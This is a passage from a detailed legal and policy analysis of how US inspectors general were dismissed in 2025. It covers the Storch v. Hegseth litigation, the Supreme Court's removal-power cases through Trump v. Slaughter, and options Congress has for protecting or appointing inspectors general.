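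Trump had sent Congress no notice. The 17 e-mails were identical and gave no reason specific to any one IG. The chair of the IGs' council replied that the removals were contrary to law and therefore void. Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Trump to supply the required notice and reasons immediately. By late September they had received no answer.

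The counts differ partly because Trump dismissed more IGs later. A report by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee counts 19, including some of these later dismissals. One was Paul Martin, the IG for the US Agency for International Development. Trump removed him in February, again without giving a reason, after his office had reported on the possible consequences of dismantling the agency.

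Some critics suspected that the dismissals were connected to Elon Musk, whom Trump had chosen to lead a cost-cutting effort. American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, a page by a group that investigates the administration, notes that several of the dismissed IGs came from agencies that had looked into Musk's companies. Robert Storch, the Defense Department's IG, had opened a review in late 2024 of whether SpaceX was following federal reporting rules meant to protect state secrets. Phyllis Fong's office at the Department of Agriculture had opened an investigation of Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, in 2022.

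This is weak evidence of motive, because a President who dismisses nearly every cabinet-level IG will dismiss some who are investigating his allies. Martin's case is more suspicious, since he was removed alone and soon after an unwelcome report. But if Trump had wanted to stop one inquiry, the 16 other dismissals would have obscured his motive, and the case-specific reasons the Act requires would have been the main way to discover it.

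### Storch v. Hegseth

On February 12, 2025, eight of the dismissed IGs sued the President and the heads of their agencies. They came from the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and the Small Business Administration. One was Christi Grimm, whom Trump had tried to replace in 2020. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the plaintiffs asked the court to rule that the e-mails had no legal effect and that the plaintiffs were still the lawful IGs, to order the agency heads to stop obstructing them, and to award them back pay.

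The table sets the case against the 30 days that the Act guarantees.

| Date | Days after the e-mails | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 12, 2025 | 19 | The eight IGs sued |
| February 14 | 21 | Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief |
| February 23 | 30 | A removal would have been lawful if Trump had given proper notice on January 24 |
| March 27 | 62 | Reyes heard arguments on a permanent order |
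| September 24 | 243 | Reyes ruled |
| June 29, 2026 | 521 | The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case for which Reyes had been waiting |
| July 20, 2026 | 542 | Reyes set the next steps |

At the emergency hearing, Reyes threatened the IGs with sanctions if they did not withdraw their request for an immediate order, which they had waited three weeks to make, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*. In March she told them to explain what harm they were still suffering, since, if reinstated, they might serve only 30 days, all on administrative leave. The 2022 Act was supposed to prevent such leave unless the President found a threat, but he had already ignored the Act's other requirements.

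In September Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by dismissing the IGs without notifying Congress or giving any rationale. She still refused to reinstate them, because courts normally issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that later compensation could not repair.

She measured that harm by what the IGs had lost under the Act, which was at most another month in office, since nobody disputed that the President could remove them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm." If she had restored them, Trump could have sent Congress a proper notice and dismissed them again a month later. She called the missing notice a statutory violation but not the kind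 of "extraordinary situation" that justifies an injunction, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*.

The judge's reasoning is sound about the IGs' own injury, but the notice rule exists mainly for Congress, and back pay can't restore its members' chance to object before a removal takes effect. Congress had not sued. Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* records that Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting the IGs, but that did not make them plaintiffs. So the court weighed the harm to eight officials who had lost a month's work, and nobody asked it to weigh the harm to Congress.

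Reyes left back pay undecided. The Supreme Court was about to hear *Slaughter*, a case about the President's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and she described the precedents limiting removal as standing on thin and "rapidly melting" ice. She paused the case and told both sides to report within 14 days of the Supreme Court's decision.

They reported on July 13, 2026, the deadline. Both sides now plan to ask for summary judgment, a ruling on the law without a trial. Reyes's July 20 order required each side to request a preliminary conference by August 3 and reply to the other by August 10, and it set the conference for the week of August 24. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, as updated on July 22, ended with that order and listed no judgment for either side.

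The rest of the case matters little to anyone but the eight plaintiffs. If Reyes limits back pay to the 30 days that the Act guaranteed, each will receive about a month's salary. The government would pay it, not the officials who ignored the law, so it would do little to discourage a future President. A ruling on whether the notice rule is constitutional would matter far more to IGs still in office.

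### The President's defense

The White House called the dismissed IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system against their political enemies" but offered no evidence about any individual. Several had served under Presidents of both parties, and Reyes listed their awards and years of service.

The government's lawyers made two more serious arguments. The first was that the clause letting a President remove an IG and the clause requiring notice are in separate sentences, so a missing notice did not delay the removal. But a duty to write "not later than 30 days before the removal" makes little sense if the removal may come first.

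The other argument was that any such limit violates Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the President. Florida and 19 other states filed a brief supporting the government (State of Florida, 2025), and Tennessee filed its own.

Soskin, the most unusual supporter, was himself among the IGs dismissed in January 2025, and he did not dispute his removal. Trump had chosen him for the Transportation Department in 2020, on the day Trump displaced Behm. Soskin argued that an IG is a principal officer who answers only to the President, since an agency head can neither remove an IG nor place one on leave, and that a President must be able to dismiss such an officer at once. He objected that the Act forces a President to keep an IG for another month even when there is good cause for removal. He considered this worse than for-cause protection, which at least allows immediate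 dismissal for misconduct.

That comparison is exaggerated. The Act lets a President send a dangerous IG home immediately if he explains why, and after 30 days he can remove any IG for any reason, which for-cause protection would forbid. Soskin's objection to the notice itself was stronger. He cited a 2019 Justice Department opinion suggesting that a duty to communicate reasons would be acceptable if it set no time limit and let the President give whatever reasons he liked, or none. The 2022 Act meets neither condition, so the department's lawyers could attack it on grounds that would not have applied to a vaguer law.

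In his brief, he also answered the senators, who had described Congress as the audience for IGs' reports. He argued that IGs now write more for the public because they must post their work online. That may be true of reports at the Transportation Department, but not of the secret reports at the CIA or NSA.

Soskin explained that IGs had kept their jobs from one President to the next because of a tradition "founded in presidential respect rather than in law." This is the most useful passage for someone designing an office, and the dismissals of January 2025 support it.

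### A notice rule without a remedy

Congress wrote the 2022 Act to stop Presidents from formally complying with the notice rule while defeating its purpose, as the White House had done in 2020. Congress assumed that the President would at least send a notice. In January 2025 he sent none, and the Act does not provide that a removal without notice is void, that the IG keeps the office and its files in the meantime, or that a court may reinstate the IG.

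Soskin pointed out that the federal law against employment discrimination expressly allows a court to order reinstatement as well as back pay, while no law does so for IGs. He also noted that courts generally cannot issue injunctions against a President. The IGs had tried to avoid this problem by directing their request at the agency heads, but he replied that agency heads have no power to restore an IG. However, the agencies had shut off the IGs' e-mail and badges, so a statute could at least order them to turn both back on.

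The civil service laws limit the reasons for which the employees they protect can be dismissed, whereas an IG can claim only a right to notice. Because of that protection, Maurene Comey, a prosecutor, won a remedy when a federal judge in New York ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed her. He reinstated her retroactively and ordered back pay from July 2025 until December, when she had taken another job, but did not return her to her post, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*.

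Delay also makes it harder to reinstate a dismissed IG, because once a successor takes office, a court must remove the new IG to restore the old one. The first full hearing in *Storch* took place 32 days after the statutory notice period would have ended, and the ruling came six months later. From March to May 2025 Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight plaintiffs, and the plaintiffs urged Reyes to rule before the Senate confirmed any of the nominees. She had not ruled when the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason, a former senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, as that department's IG.

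Congress could have enforced the rule itself. In 2020 Grassley blocked two nominees and received the explanations he sought eight days later. In 2025 a letter he sent with Durbin went unanswered for at least eight months, and the Senate still confirmed new IGs, including Peter Thomson at the CIA. Senators of the President's party may agree with a dismissal, or may not think it worth a fight with the White House. A statute that leaves enforcement to them will therefore protect an IG least when one party holds both the presidency and the Senate.

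The Act's rule on acting IGs has held up better, but it has not prevented interference. By September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three IG offices. Government Executive reported that he may do this as long as the replacement already works for an IG. One of those replaced was René Rocque at the Department of Education, who had told Congress that officials there were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. Because of the rule, her office did not pass to one of the managers under investigation. But an acting IG elsewhere could still conclude that they might be replaced for informing Congress.

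Drafters of a notice rule should plan for a President who ignores it. The statute should say that a removal has no effect until the notice reaches Congress and the 30 days have run, and that the IG keeps their pay, staff and access until then. It should name who may sue, including Congress or its committees, because they lose the most when no notice comes. It should also bar anyone else from running the office while the case is pending and require the court to decide quickly. These clauses would answer the doubt Reyes raised in March 2025 about what reinstatement would achieve. They would also be open to the constitutional challenge the government made in *Storch*, which no court has yet decided for IGs.

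## Whether the Constitution allows protection from removal

The Constitution mentions only one way to remove an official, impeachment by Congress. The Supreme Court has inferred from Article II's grant of executive power that the President can also dismiss officials. The Court's decisions determine how far Congress may go beyond the 2022 notice rule, including whether it may give an IG for-cause protection.

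No court has settled whether the Constitution allows Congress to protect an IG from removal, so a drafter has to predict the answer from cases about other officials. This means separating holdings, the points a court had to settle to decide a case, from dicta, remarks that the result did not depend on. Holdings bind lower courts. Lower courts may depart from dicta, though they seldom ignore recent dicta from the Supreme Court.

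### The cases from 1926 to 2026

President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. Myers sued for back pay and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice Taft, a former President, wrote that because the President is responsible for carrying out the laws, he must be able to dismiss the people who do it for him. Taft left in place *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which let Congress restrict the dismissal of a naval cadet engineer appointed by the Secretary of the Navy. He thought Congress could limit removal when it let a department head appoint a lesser officer.

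***Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935)** arose after President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power, because it aided Congress by investigating and reporting, and aided the courts by advising them on remedies. Congress later created dozens of independent commissions on this basis.

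***Morrison v. Olson* (1988).** A panel of judges had appointed an independent counsel, Alexia Morrison, to investigate a former Justice Department official. The Attorney General could remove her only for good cause. The Court upheld this protection 7–1. It found that she was an inferior officer, meaning one with limited authority who works under a higher officer below the President, and that the protection did not keep the President from doing his own job. Of the officials in these cases, Morrison did the work most like an IG's, and she had more power because she could prosecute.

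***Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010)** concerned an accounting board whose members the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove only for cause. The Court and the parties assumed that the President could likewise remove the commissioners only for cause. The Court held this double protection unconstitutional, 5–4. It struck down the board members' protection but left the board in operation. It also held that a commission can be the head of a department and so may appoint inferior officers.

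***Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020).** The Court struck down for-cause protection for the bureau's single director, again 5–4. Chief Justice Roberts described removal at will as the general rule and recognized only two exceptions, one for expert commissions without substantial executive power and one for inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority."

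In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter, and told them that their service did not fit his priorities. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor* except the observation that an agency with "no part of the executive power" may be independent. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented, arguing that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years.

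Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (June 29, 2026), Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined the three *Slaughter* dissenters to keep her in her post while she sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority upheld for-cause protection for the governors because the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept at a distance from the President. The majority also held that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to answer the charges before removal. Justice Barrett, in dissent, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

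An IG would struggle to use the historical argument that protected Cook. The Continental Army had an inspector general, but he served its commander. The closest civilian precedent is the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled the government's accounts from 1789. Madison suggested that such an officer perhaps should not serve at the pleasure of the President, and Sotomayor relied on this. Roberts answered that Madison had proposed a fixed term of years "unless sooner removed by the President." Under that reading, the President could remove the Comptroller at will.

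### Whether an inspector general exercises executive power

Roberts declined to define executive power because the FTC was nowhere near its boundary. But he wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties." An IG who reads an agency's files and reports on them to Congress takes no action against private parties.

Two other passages in *Slaughter* support protecting an IG from removal, because informing Congress is half of an IG's legal duty. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions. He also cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 decision on the Federal Election Commission, to say that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely aid the legislature. Justice Thomas did not join the part of the opinion with the *Buckley* passage, but the other five justices in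 the majority did.

But Roberts added that Congress may not "foist those agencies upon the President," and an IG works inside an executive agency under its head's general supervision. He summed up the ruling as covering everyone within the President's "general administrative control." In criticizing *Humphrey's*, he also counted investigative powers as quintessentially executive. The Justice Department made a similar point about dual reporting in 1977.

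An IG's limited powers may not justify protection from removal either. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), a case about the agency that oversees the government-backed mortgage companies, the Court declined to make the President's power to remove an agency head depend on how much authority that head has.

Most IGs also have some power over private parties, such as subpoenas and arrests. A court looking for executive power in the office would look first at these powers. If Congress gives the IC IG the arrest powers that Fox has requested, the office will be better at criminal cases but will have a weaker constitutional claim to protection from removal. A drafter who wants for-cause protection should leave arrests and searches to the FBI. Giving up subpoenas would limit the IG more, because contractors hold many of the records of secret programs, though their contracts could require them to open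 their files to the IG.

The claim that an IG has no executive power will probably fail for the office in its present form. A court could accept it for an official who only reads documents, interviews people and reports, but that official would still have to justify being in the executive branch.

### Whether an inspector general is an inferior officer

If an IG does exercise executive power, protection from removal depends mainly on whether the IG is a principal or an inferior officer. *Slaughter* concerned principal officers, who answer only to the President. Congress has more freedom to protect inferior officers, and under the Constitution it can let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint them.

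In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), a case about military judges, the Court described inferior officers as those whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises at some level. If Soskin's argument in *Storch* is right, IGs do not fit this description, because agency heads cannot dismiss them.

There are three replies to Soskin:

- An IG makes no final decisions that bind anyone. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court objected to patent judges because they issued final rulings that no superior could review, but an agency head can reject any IG's recommendation.
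- Presidential appointment does not make someone a principal officer. The postmaster in *Myers* had a presidential appointment and a minor job.
- Heads of secret agencies have more control than Soskin described, because they can block some inquiries.

The power to block an inquiry is one of the worst features of the intelligence statutes for oversight, but it is also good evidence that the IC IG has a supervisor. Repealing that power to make the IG more independent would also make the IG look more like a principal officer, whom the President must be able to dismiss at will. Keeping a narrow power to postpone inquiries, with notice to Congress, may be better than giving the IG complete freedom.

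For-cause protection also weakens the argument that an IG is an inferior officer, because it limits the agency head's power to dismiss the IG. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court found that members of a health advisory panel were inferior officers partly because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could remove them at will. In *Morrison*, though, a good-cause rule did not prevent the independent counsel from being an inferior officer.

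The exception described in *Seila Law* also requires limited duties and "no policymaking or administrative authority." An IG makes no agency policy, but does hire staff, manage a budget and choose what to investigate across the whole agency for years, whereas the independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson* had one case. An IG in an intelligence agency is probably an inferior officer. It is less clear whether the IG of an ordinary department is one.

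#### What *Slaughter* did to inferior officers

The majority in *Slaughter* did not decide whether inferior officers may keep for-cause protection. Justice Gorsuch, in his concurrence, described the holding as about principal officers. But Roberts quoted Madison on a chain of dependence that runs from "the lowest officers" up to the President. Sotomayor pointed out that this logic has no obvious limit, and that the government's lawyers had not denied at argument that it extends to inferior officers.

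Outside readers came to similar conclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the President could directly remove an inferior officer whom a department head appointed. The law firm Jones Day (2026) advised that the *Slaughter* decision creates an opening for arguments against removal protection for inferior officers and civil servants. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's broad language could give the President direct control over nearly all federal employees.

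Metzger was describing what the language could support, and the Court may never go that far. To win, an IG would need two votes besides those of the three dissenters. Roberts and Kavanaugh are the most likely, since their votes made the majority in *Cook*, but they relied on the history of national banks and the risk to the economy, and neither reason applies to an IG.

### Whether a notice rule limits removal

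The 2022 Act lets a President remove an IG for any reason, so it appears to raise fewer constitutional problems than a for-cause rule, but its three requirements carry different levels of risk.

The duty to tell Congress the reasons for a removal is the constitutionally safest protection. It does not change who leaves office or when. Congress may ask the executive for information about most things, and the President remains free to give a reason that Congress dislikes. The main objection is that a duty to explain might discourage a President from removing someone. This objection is weak after *Slaughter*, because Roberts defended removal at will as a way to let the public know whom to blame, and an explanation helps the public know that.

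The 30-day wait is less secure. It prevents the President from removing an inspector general immediately, and Roberts compared the removal power to the pardon and the veto, which Congress cannot modify. If a court takes that comparison literally, even a day's delay is a modification. The opinion also rejected Slaughter's proposal that Congress may require the President to follow reasonable "processes" before removing an official, although the processes she was defending came with a list of permitted causes. In the wait's favor, it is short and leaves the decision to the President alone, whereas the Senate in *Myers* could have refused its consent forever.

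The rule that an IG must keep working during the 30 days is the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a President with people "with whom he cannot work." The Act's exception for threats to the government's interests weakens the rule as a protection, but it also makes the rule easier to defend and could be why it survives in court.

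*Cook* does not settle any of this. The Court required notice and a hearing for a governor who has a fixed term and valid for-cause protection. An IG who serves at will has nothing to contest at a hearing, because the President needs no cause. However, the Court did treat "minimum process," which may exist only on paper, as compatible with the President's role at the Federal Reserve. A government lawyer would find it hard to argue that a letter to Congress burdens the President more than that process does.

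### The arguments for and against a for-cause rule

The argument for protection from removal is strongest for an IG appointed by a department head. The table shows each side's premises and the basis for each.

| Side | Premise | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| For | Congress may let a department head appoint an inferior officer | The text of the Constitution |
| For | An IG is an inferior officer | Open, though *Edmond* is a holding on the test |
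| For | Congress may restrict the removal of an inferior officer whom a department head appoints | The holding in *Perkins* |
| For | Protecting an IG leaves the President able to do his job | Open, though *Morrison* is a holding on the test |
| Against | The executive power belongs to the President alone | The text, and the holdings in *Myers* and *Slaughter* |
| Against | Anyone who exercises that power must serve at will | A holding for the heads of agencies like the FTC, and dicta for lower ranks |
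| Against | An IG exercises executive power | Open, with dicta in *Slaughter* on both sides |
| Against | It does not matter that an IG's power is small | A holding in *Collins* for agency heads, but *Seila Law* preserved an exception for inferior officers with limited duties |

The argument for protection relies on old holdings that the Court has not overruled, and the argument against relies on recent dicta. The outcome may therefore differ from court to court. Lower courts must follow *Perkins* and *Morrison* even if they expect the Supreme Court to abandon them. In Slaughter's case, a district judge and a divided appeals court likewise followed *Humphrey's* and ruled for her. The Supreme Court then blocked the order that kept her in office, took the case and ruled against her.

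The weakest premise in the argument for protecting IGs from removal is that their work leaves the President able to do his job. That seems obvious for an audit of travel expenses, but less so for a covert action the President has personally approved, where an inquiry may delay the operation or frighten a foreign partner. A court would probably look at what the IG can do to the program. If the IG can only read and report, the President keeps full control of the operation and loses control only over what the intelligence committees learn. Congress has a strong claim to that information because it funds the program.

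The weakest premise in the case against protection is that the rule for commissioners extends to officers of every rank. The Constitution lets Congress give courts or department heads, rather than the President, the power to appoint inferior officers. It would be odd if the President could then immediately dismiss the person they chose. Roberts would presumably reply that the officer uses the President's power no matter who made the appointment.

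The argument for protection is much weaker if the President appoints the IG with the Senate's consent, because *Perkins* does not apply. *Myers* concerned an official appointed that way, and Taft tied Congress's power over removal to its decision to give the appointment to someone else. The four main IGs for secret work are all appointed by the President with the Senate's consent.

### The Special Counsel's lawsuit of 2025

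A lawsuit over a similar office, the Office of Special Counsel, shows how these arguments work in practice. The Office protects federal employees from retaliation and receives their disclosures of wrongdoing. It is unrelated to the prosecutors called special counsels whom the Justice Department appoints for sensitive cases. The President appoints the head of the Office to a five-year term with the Senate's consent, and by law may remove that person only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

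On February 7, 2025, two weeks after the e-mails to the IGs, the White House dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in an e-mail that gave no cause. He sued three days later. Judge Amy Berman Jackson temporarily reinstated him, and on February 21 the Supreme Court put off deciding the government's request to lift her order. On March 1 she ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and the for-cause rule constitutional. On March 5 an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. Dellinger dropped the case the next day, saying his chances at the Supreme Court were poor and that his office would meanwhile lose its independence.

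Congress had clearly given Dellinger for-cause protection, which IGs lack, so nobody disputed that his dismissal broke the statute. He could also cite a dictum in *Seila Law*, where Chief Justice Roberts distinguished the Special Counsel from the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the Special Counsel does not bind private parties. An IG with for-cause protection could cite the same dictum.

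Dellinger's power to do more than report weakened his case for protection from removal. The Special Counsel can bring cases before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes over federal employment. While the judge's order kept him in office, Dellinger asked the board to stop the mass dismissal of employees who were still on probation. On March 5 the board ordered the Department of Agriculture to take back more than 5,000 of them for 45 days. An IG could only have written a report about the dismissals, whereas the government could reasonably argue that Dellinger was using executive power against the President's own policy.

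An IG therefore has a better argument on the substance than Dellinger had, but would face the same timing problem. In May 2025 the Supreme Court blocked orders that had reinstated members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board. It reasoned that the government risked more harm from a removed officer continuing to use executive power than the officer risked from being kept out of office.

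*Cook* improves an IG's chances somewhat. The Court held that judges may keep a removed officer in place during a lawsuit if the officer would otherwise qualify for a preliminary injunction. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a clarification that could apply beyond the Federal Reserve. But to qualify, the officer must show a likelihood of winning and irreparable harm, among other things, and the *Storch* judge did not think a lost month of work was irreparable harm. A for-cause rule would help an IG show such harm, since an IG who could have stayed for years loses far more than a month.

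### Four legal forms and their risks

The ratings below are predictions about how courts will treat each form after *Slaughter*.

| Form | Existing example | Who can dismiss the IG | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | Most IGs under the 2022 Act | The President, for any reason | Low for the reasons, moderate for the 30-day wait, higher for the right to keep working |
| For-cause protection for a presidential appointee | The bill that the House passed in 2021 | The President, for listed causes | High |
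| Appointment and for-cause removal by a department head or board | The Postal Service IG | The department head or board, for cause | Moderate |
| Officer of Congress who only informs | The Comptroller General, who heads GAO | Congress, for listed causes | Low |

#### For-cause protection for a presidential appointee

*Myers* is a serious obstacle to a rule like the one in the House bill, and *Slaughter* removed the precedent that supporters would have cited in reply. Before June 2026, Congress could argue that an IG resembled the investigating and reporting side of the old FTC. It can now make that argument only for an IG with no executive power. Removal protection might be easier to defend for the intelligence IGs than for the IGs of large civilian departments, because agency heads supervise the intelligence IGs more closely, but few lawyers would advise relying on that difference.

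#### The Postal Service model

The President appoints up to nine governors to run the Postal Service, with the Senate's consent. The governors appoint its IG to a seven-year term and may remove the IG only for cause, with the written agreement of at least seven governors. A President who wants the IG removed has to persuade seven governors or replace enough of them.

An IG appointed by a board of governors has the strongest claim to protection under *Perkins*, because the President does not make the appointment. *Free Enterprise Fund* supports that claim by holding that a board can be a department head. But it also struck down an arrangement with two layers of protection from removal, and this IG has two, because the law lets the President remove the governors only for cause. *Slaughter* may have solved that problem, because if the governors now serve at will, only the IG's own layer remains,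 and the Court has accepted a single layer for some inferior officers.

The same change makes the protection weaker in practice. A President who can dismiss governors at will can remove those who refuse to act, although getting seven votes would require new appointees and the Senate's consent. The seven-vote rule also makes removal impossible when fewer than seven governors are in office. The Postal Service had no Senate-confirmed governors from December 2016 to August 2018, so nobody could have removed the IG under this rule. A court would look unfavorably on an officer whom no one can dismiss. A drafter should therefore set the threshold as a share of the members in office, with a minimum number.

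None of the main intelligence agencies has a board at its head. The law is simpler when a department has a single head, because a Secretary serves at will and there is only one layer of protection from removal. But the President then needs to replace only one person to have an inspector general dismissed. In 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor, whom a Justice Department regulation protected. The Attorney General and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed Cox that night. A federal judge later found the dismissal illegal, but Cox did not return.

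Letting the agency's head appoint the IG also creates the problem Kepplinger described, because the IG then owes the job to the person under audit. *Morrison* suggests that Congress could avoid this by letting judges choose the IG and letting the agency head remove one only for cause, as with the independent counsel. The appointing court would need a reasonable connection to the IG's work, since the Supreme Court warned in *Morrison* against appointments that do not fit a court's normal functions. For a secret agency, the court that reviews intelligence surveillance would be a more natural choice than one that mainly hears tax cases.

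#### An officer of Congress

Congress can avoid the removal problem by putting its informant in its own branch, but *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits the powers that informant can have. A 1985 law on the federal deficit let the Comptroller General determine spending cuts that the President then had to carry out. Congress can remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for listed causes, such as neglect of duty. The Court struck down the Comptroller General's power over the cuts 7–2, holding that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. It left in place the Comptroller General's ordinary work of auditing agencies and reporting to Congress.

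An officer of Congress may therefore inspect and inform but not command, a limit that both *Buckley* and *Slaughter* support. An IG who informs Congress stays within it. The Supreme Court recently let Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights at the Library of Congress, keep working while she challenged her removal, though it said that this was not a ruling on the merits. Her case shows that Presidents may also test the boundary of the legislative branch.

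The low risk applies only to the officer's tenure. Getting into secret programs would be much harder, because the executive branch decides who receives a clearance and can treat an officer of Congress as an outsider. In 2002 the Comptroller General, David Walker, sued Vice President Cheney for records of an energy policy group. A federal judge dismissed the case because Walker had not suffered the personal injury needed to sue. Walker did not get the records, even though the President could not have fired him over the dispute.

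An IG inside the agency has good access but can be fired more easily than an officer of Congress. If the IG had to share findings with a cleared officer of Congress as they emerged, the officer could make up for having less access, and firing the IG would come too late to hide the findings. The executive branch would probably object that this gives Congress control over an executive inquiry. The arrangement is easier to defend if the officer receives copies and gives no instructions.

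#### What happens if a court strikes out the protection

A court that found an IG's removal protection unconstitutional would rarely abolish the office as well. In *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law*, the Court removed the invalid protection and kept the rest of the law, and in *Slaughter* Roberts described this as the Court's normal approach. Congress can therefore try a for-cause rule with little risk to the IG's powers. But if Congress replaced the notice rule with a for-cause rule and a court struck down the new rule, the President could dismiss the IG without telling Congress.

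## Ways to disable an inspector general without dismissing one

Even if courts upheld a rule against dismissing IGs, it would protect only the person in the post. An administration that wants less oversight can leave the post empty, fill it with an ally, or take away the staff, money and files the IG needs. Many of these steps are legal, and most could have an innocent explanation. The best evidence of interference is therefore a written account from the IG's own office or a comparison with similar offices.

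### Leaving the post vacant

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, 32 percent of Senate-confirmed IG posts were vacant. After the dismissals, the share rose to more than 70 percent, according to Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, an analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce.

An IG vacancy can last well over a year. Trump dismissed the Interior Department's IG, Mark Greenblatt, on January 24, 2025. The 2022 Act's 210-day deadline for a nomination or an explanation passed in August 2025, and Trump nominated a successor about a year later. The post had been vacant for 663 days when the nominee had his Senate hearing on November 18, 2026.

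The deputy, Caryl Brzymialkiewicz, has run Interior's office in the meantime. An acting IG can do the job well but is easier to push out. Joe Allen was acting IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2025 he sent prosecutors a report on an internal inquiry into whether the agency's director, Bill Pulte, had improperly obtained the mortgage records of Trump's opponents. Officials later asked Allen to step down, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Talking Points Memo. Pulte denies improperly obtaining files, and the timing alone does not prove why Allen was asked to leave.

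Vacancies are the easiest of these methods to detect, since Senate-confirmed posts are public even in secret agencies.

### Naming a loyal successor

Only the Senate can enforce the rule that Presidents choose IGs without regard to party. Section 3033 does not bar a nominee who works for the official they would oversee. When Trump chose Christopher Fox as IC IG, Fox was a senior adviser to DNI Tulsi Gabbard and the acting head of her information management office, as he wrote in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Mr. Christopher Fox* (2025).

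In the same answers, Fox said the DNI could not order him to open an inquiry or dictate its outcome, but that his discretionary work should support the DNI's priorities "where appropriate." He promised that employees would not need an agency's consent to take an urgent concern to the committees, yet the complaint about Gabbard waited for her approval for more than three months after he took office. His office's 2026 report, however, was unusually frank about poor access to records. An employee with a complaint about the DNI's office would have reason to hesitate, although Fox's record so far does not prove that he protects his former employer. A statute could bar anyone who has worked for the agency head in the past few years from becoming the agency's inspector general.

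Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before she became the department's IG. Her office still published a report in September 2026 that was awkward for the department (Military Times, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, 2026). The department had told Congress that it had ended 446 contract actions worth $120.9 billion. Mason's office found that 78 had never ended, and that one contract listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. The department blamed some of the errors on a faulty dashboard and on employees unfamiliar with contracting terms. Two senators outside the President's party had requested the review, so it is better evidence that Mason's office answers Congress than that it looks for such problems on its own.

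An IG's loyalty may show more in the choice of subjects. Broadwater (2026), in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*, reported that some new appointees were pursuing alleged fraud in the states instead of scrutinizing their own agencies. Fraud in federal programs run by states is a proper subject for an IG, but it becomes a concern when it crowds out work on the agency's leaders, which an outsider can see from a list of open projects. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an Executive Functions commentary on presidential power, called the view that Trump has brought IGs under his control "largely, but not entirely, correct," and put much of the responsibility on Congress.

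### Placing the agency head's staff in the office

The best-documented interference of this period took place in the IC IG's office before Fox arrived. Greenblatt writes in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* that Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, there on May 9, 2025. Kirk had co-written a chapter on the federal workforce for Project 2025, a conservative plan for a new administration. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes him as a former White House budget official, but his official biography, ODNI's *Chief Operating Officer*, lists the Office of Personnel Management instead.

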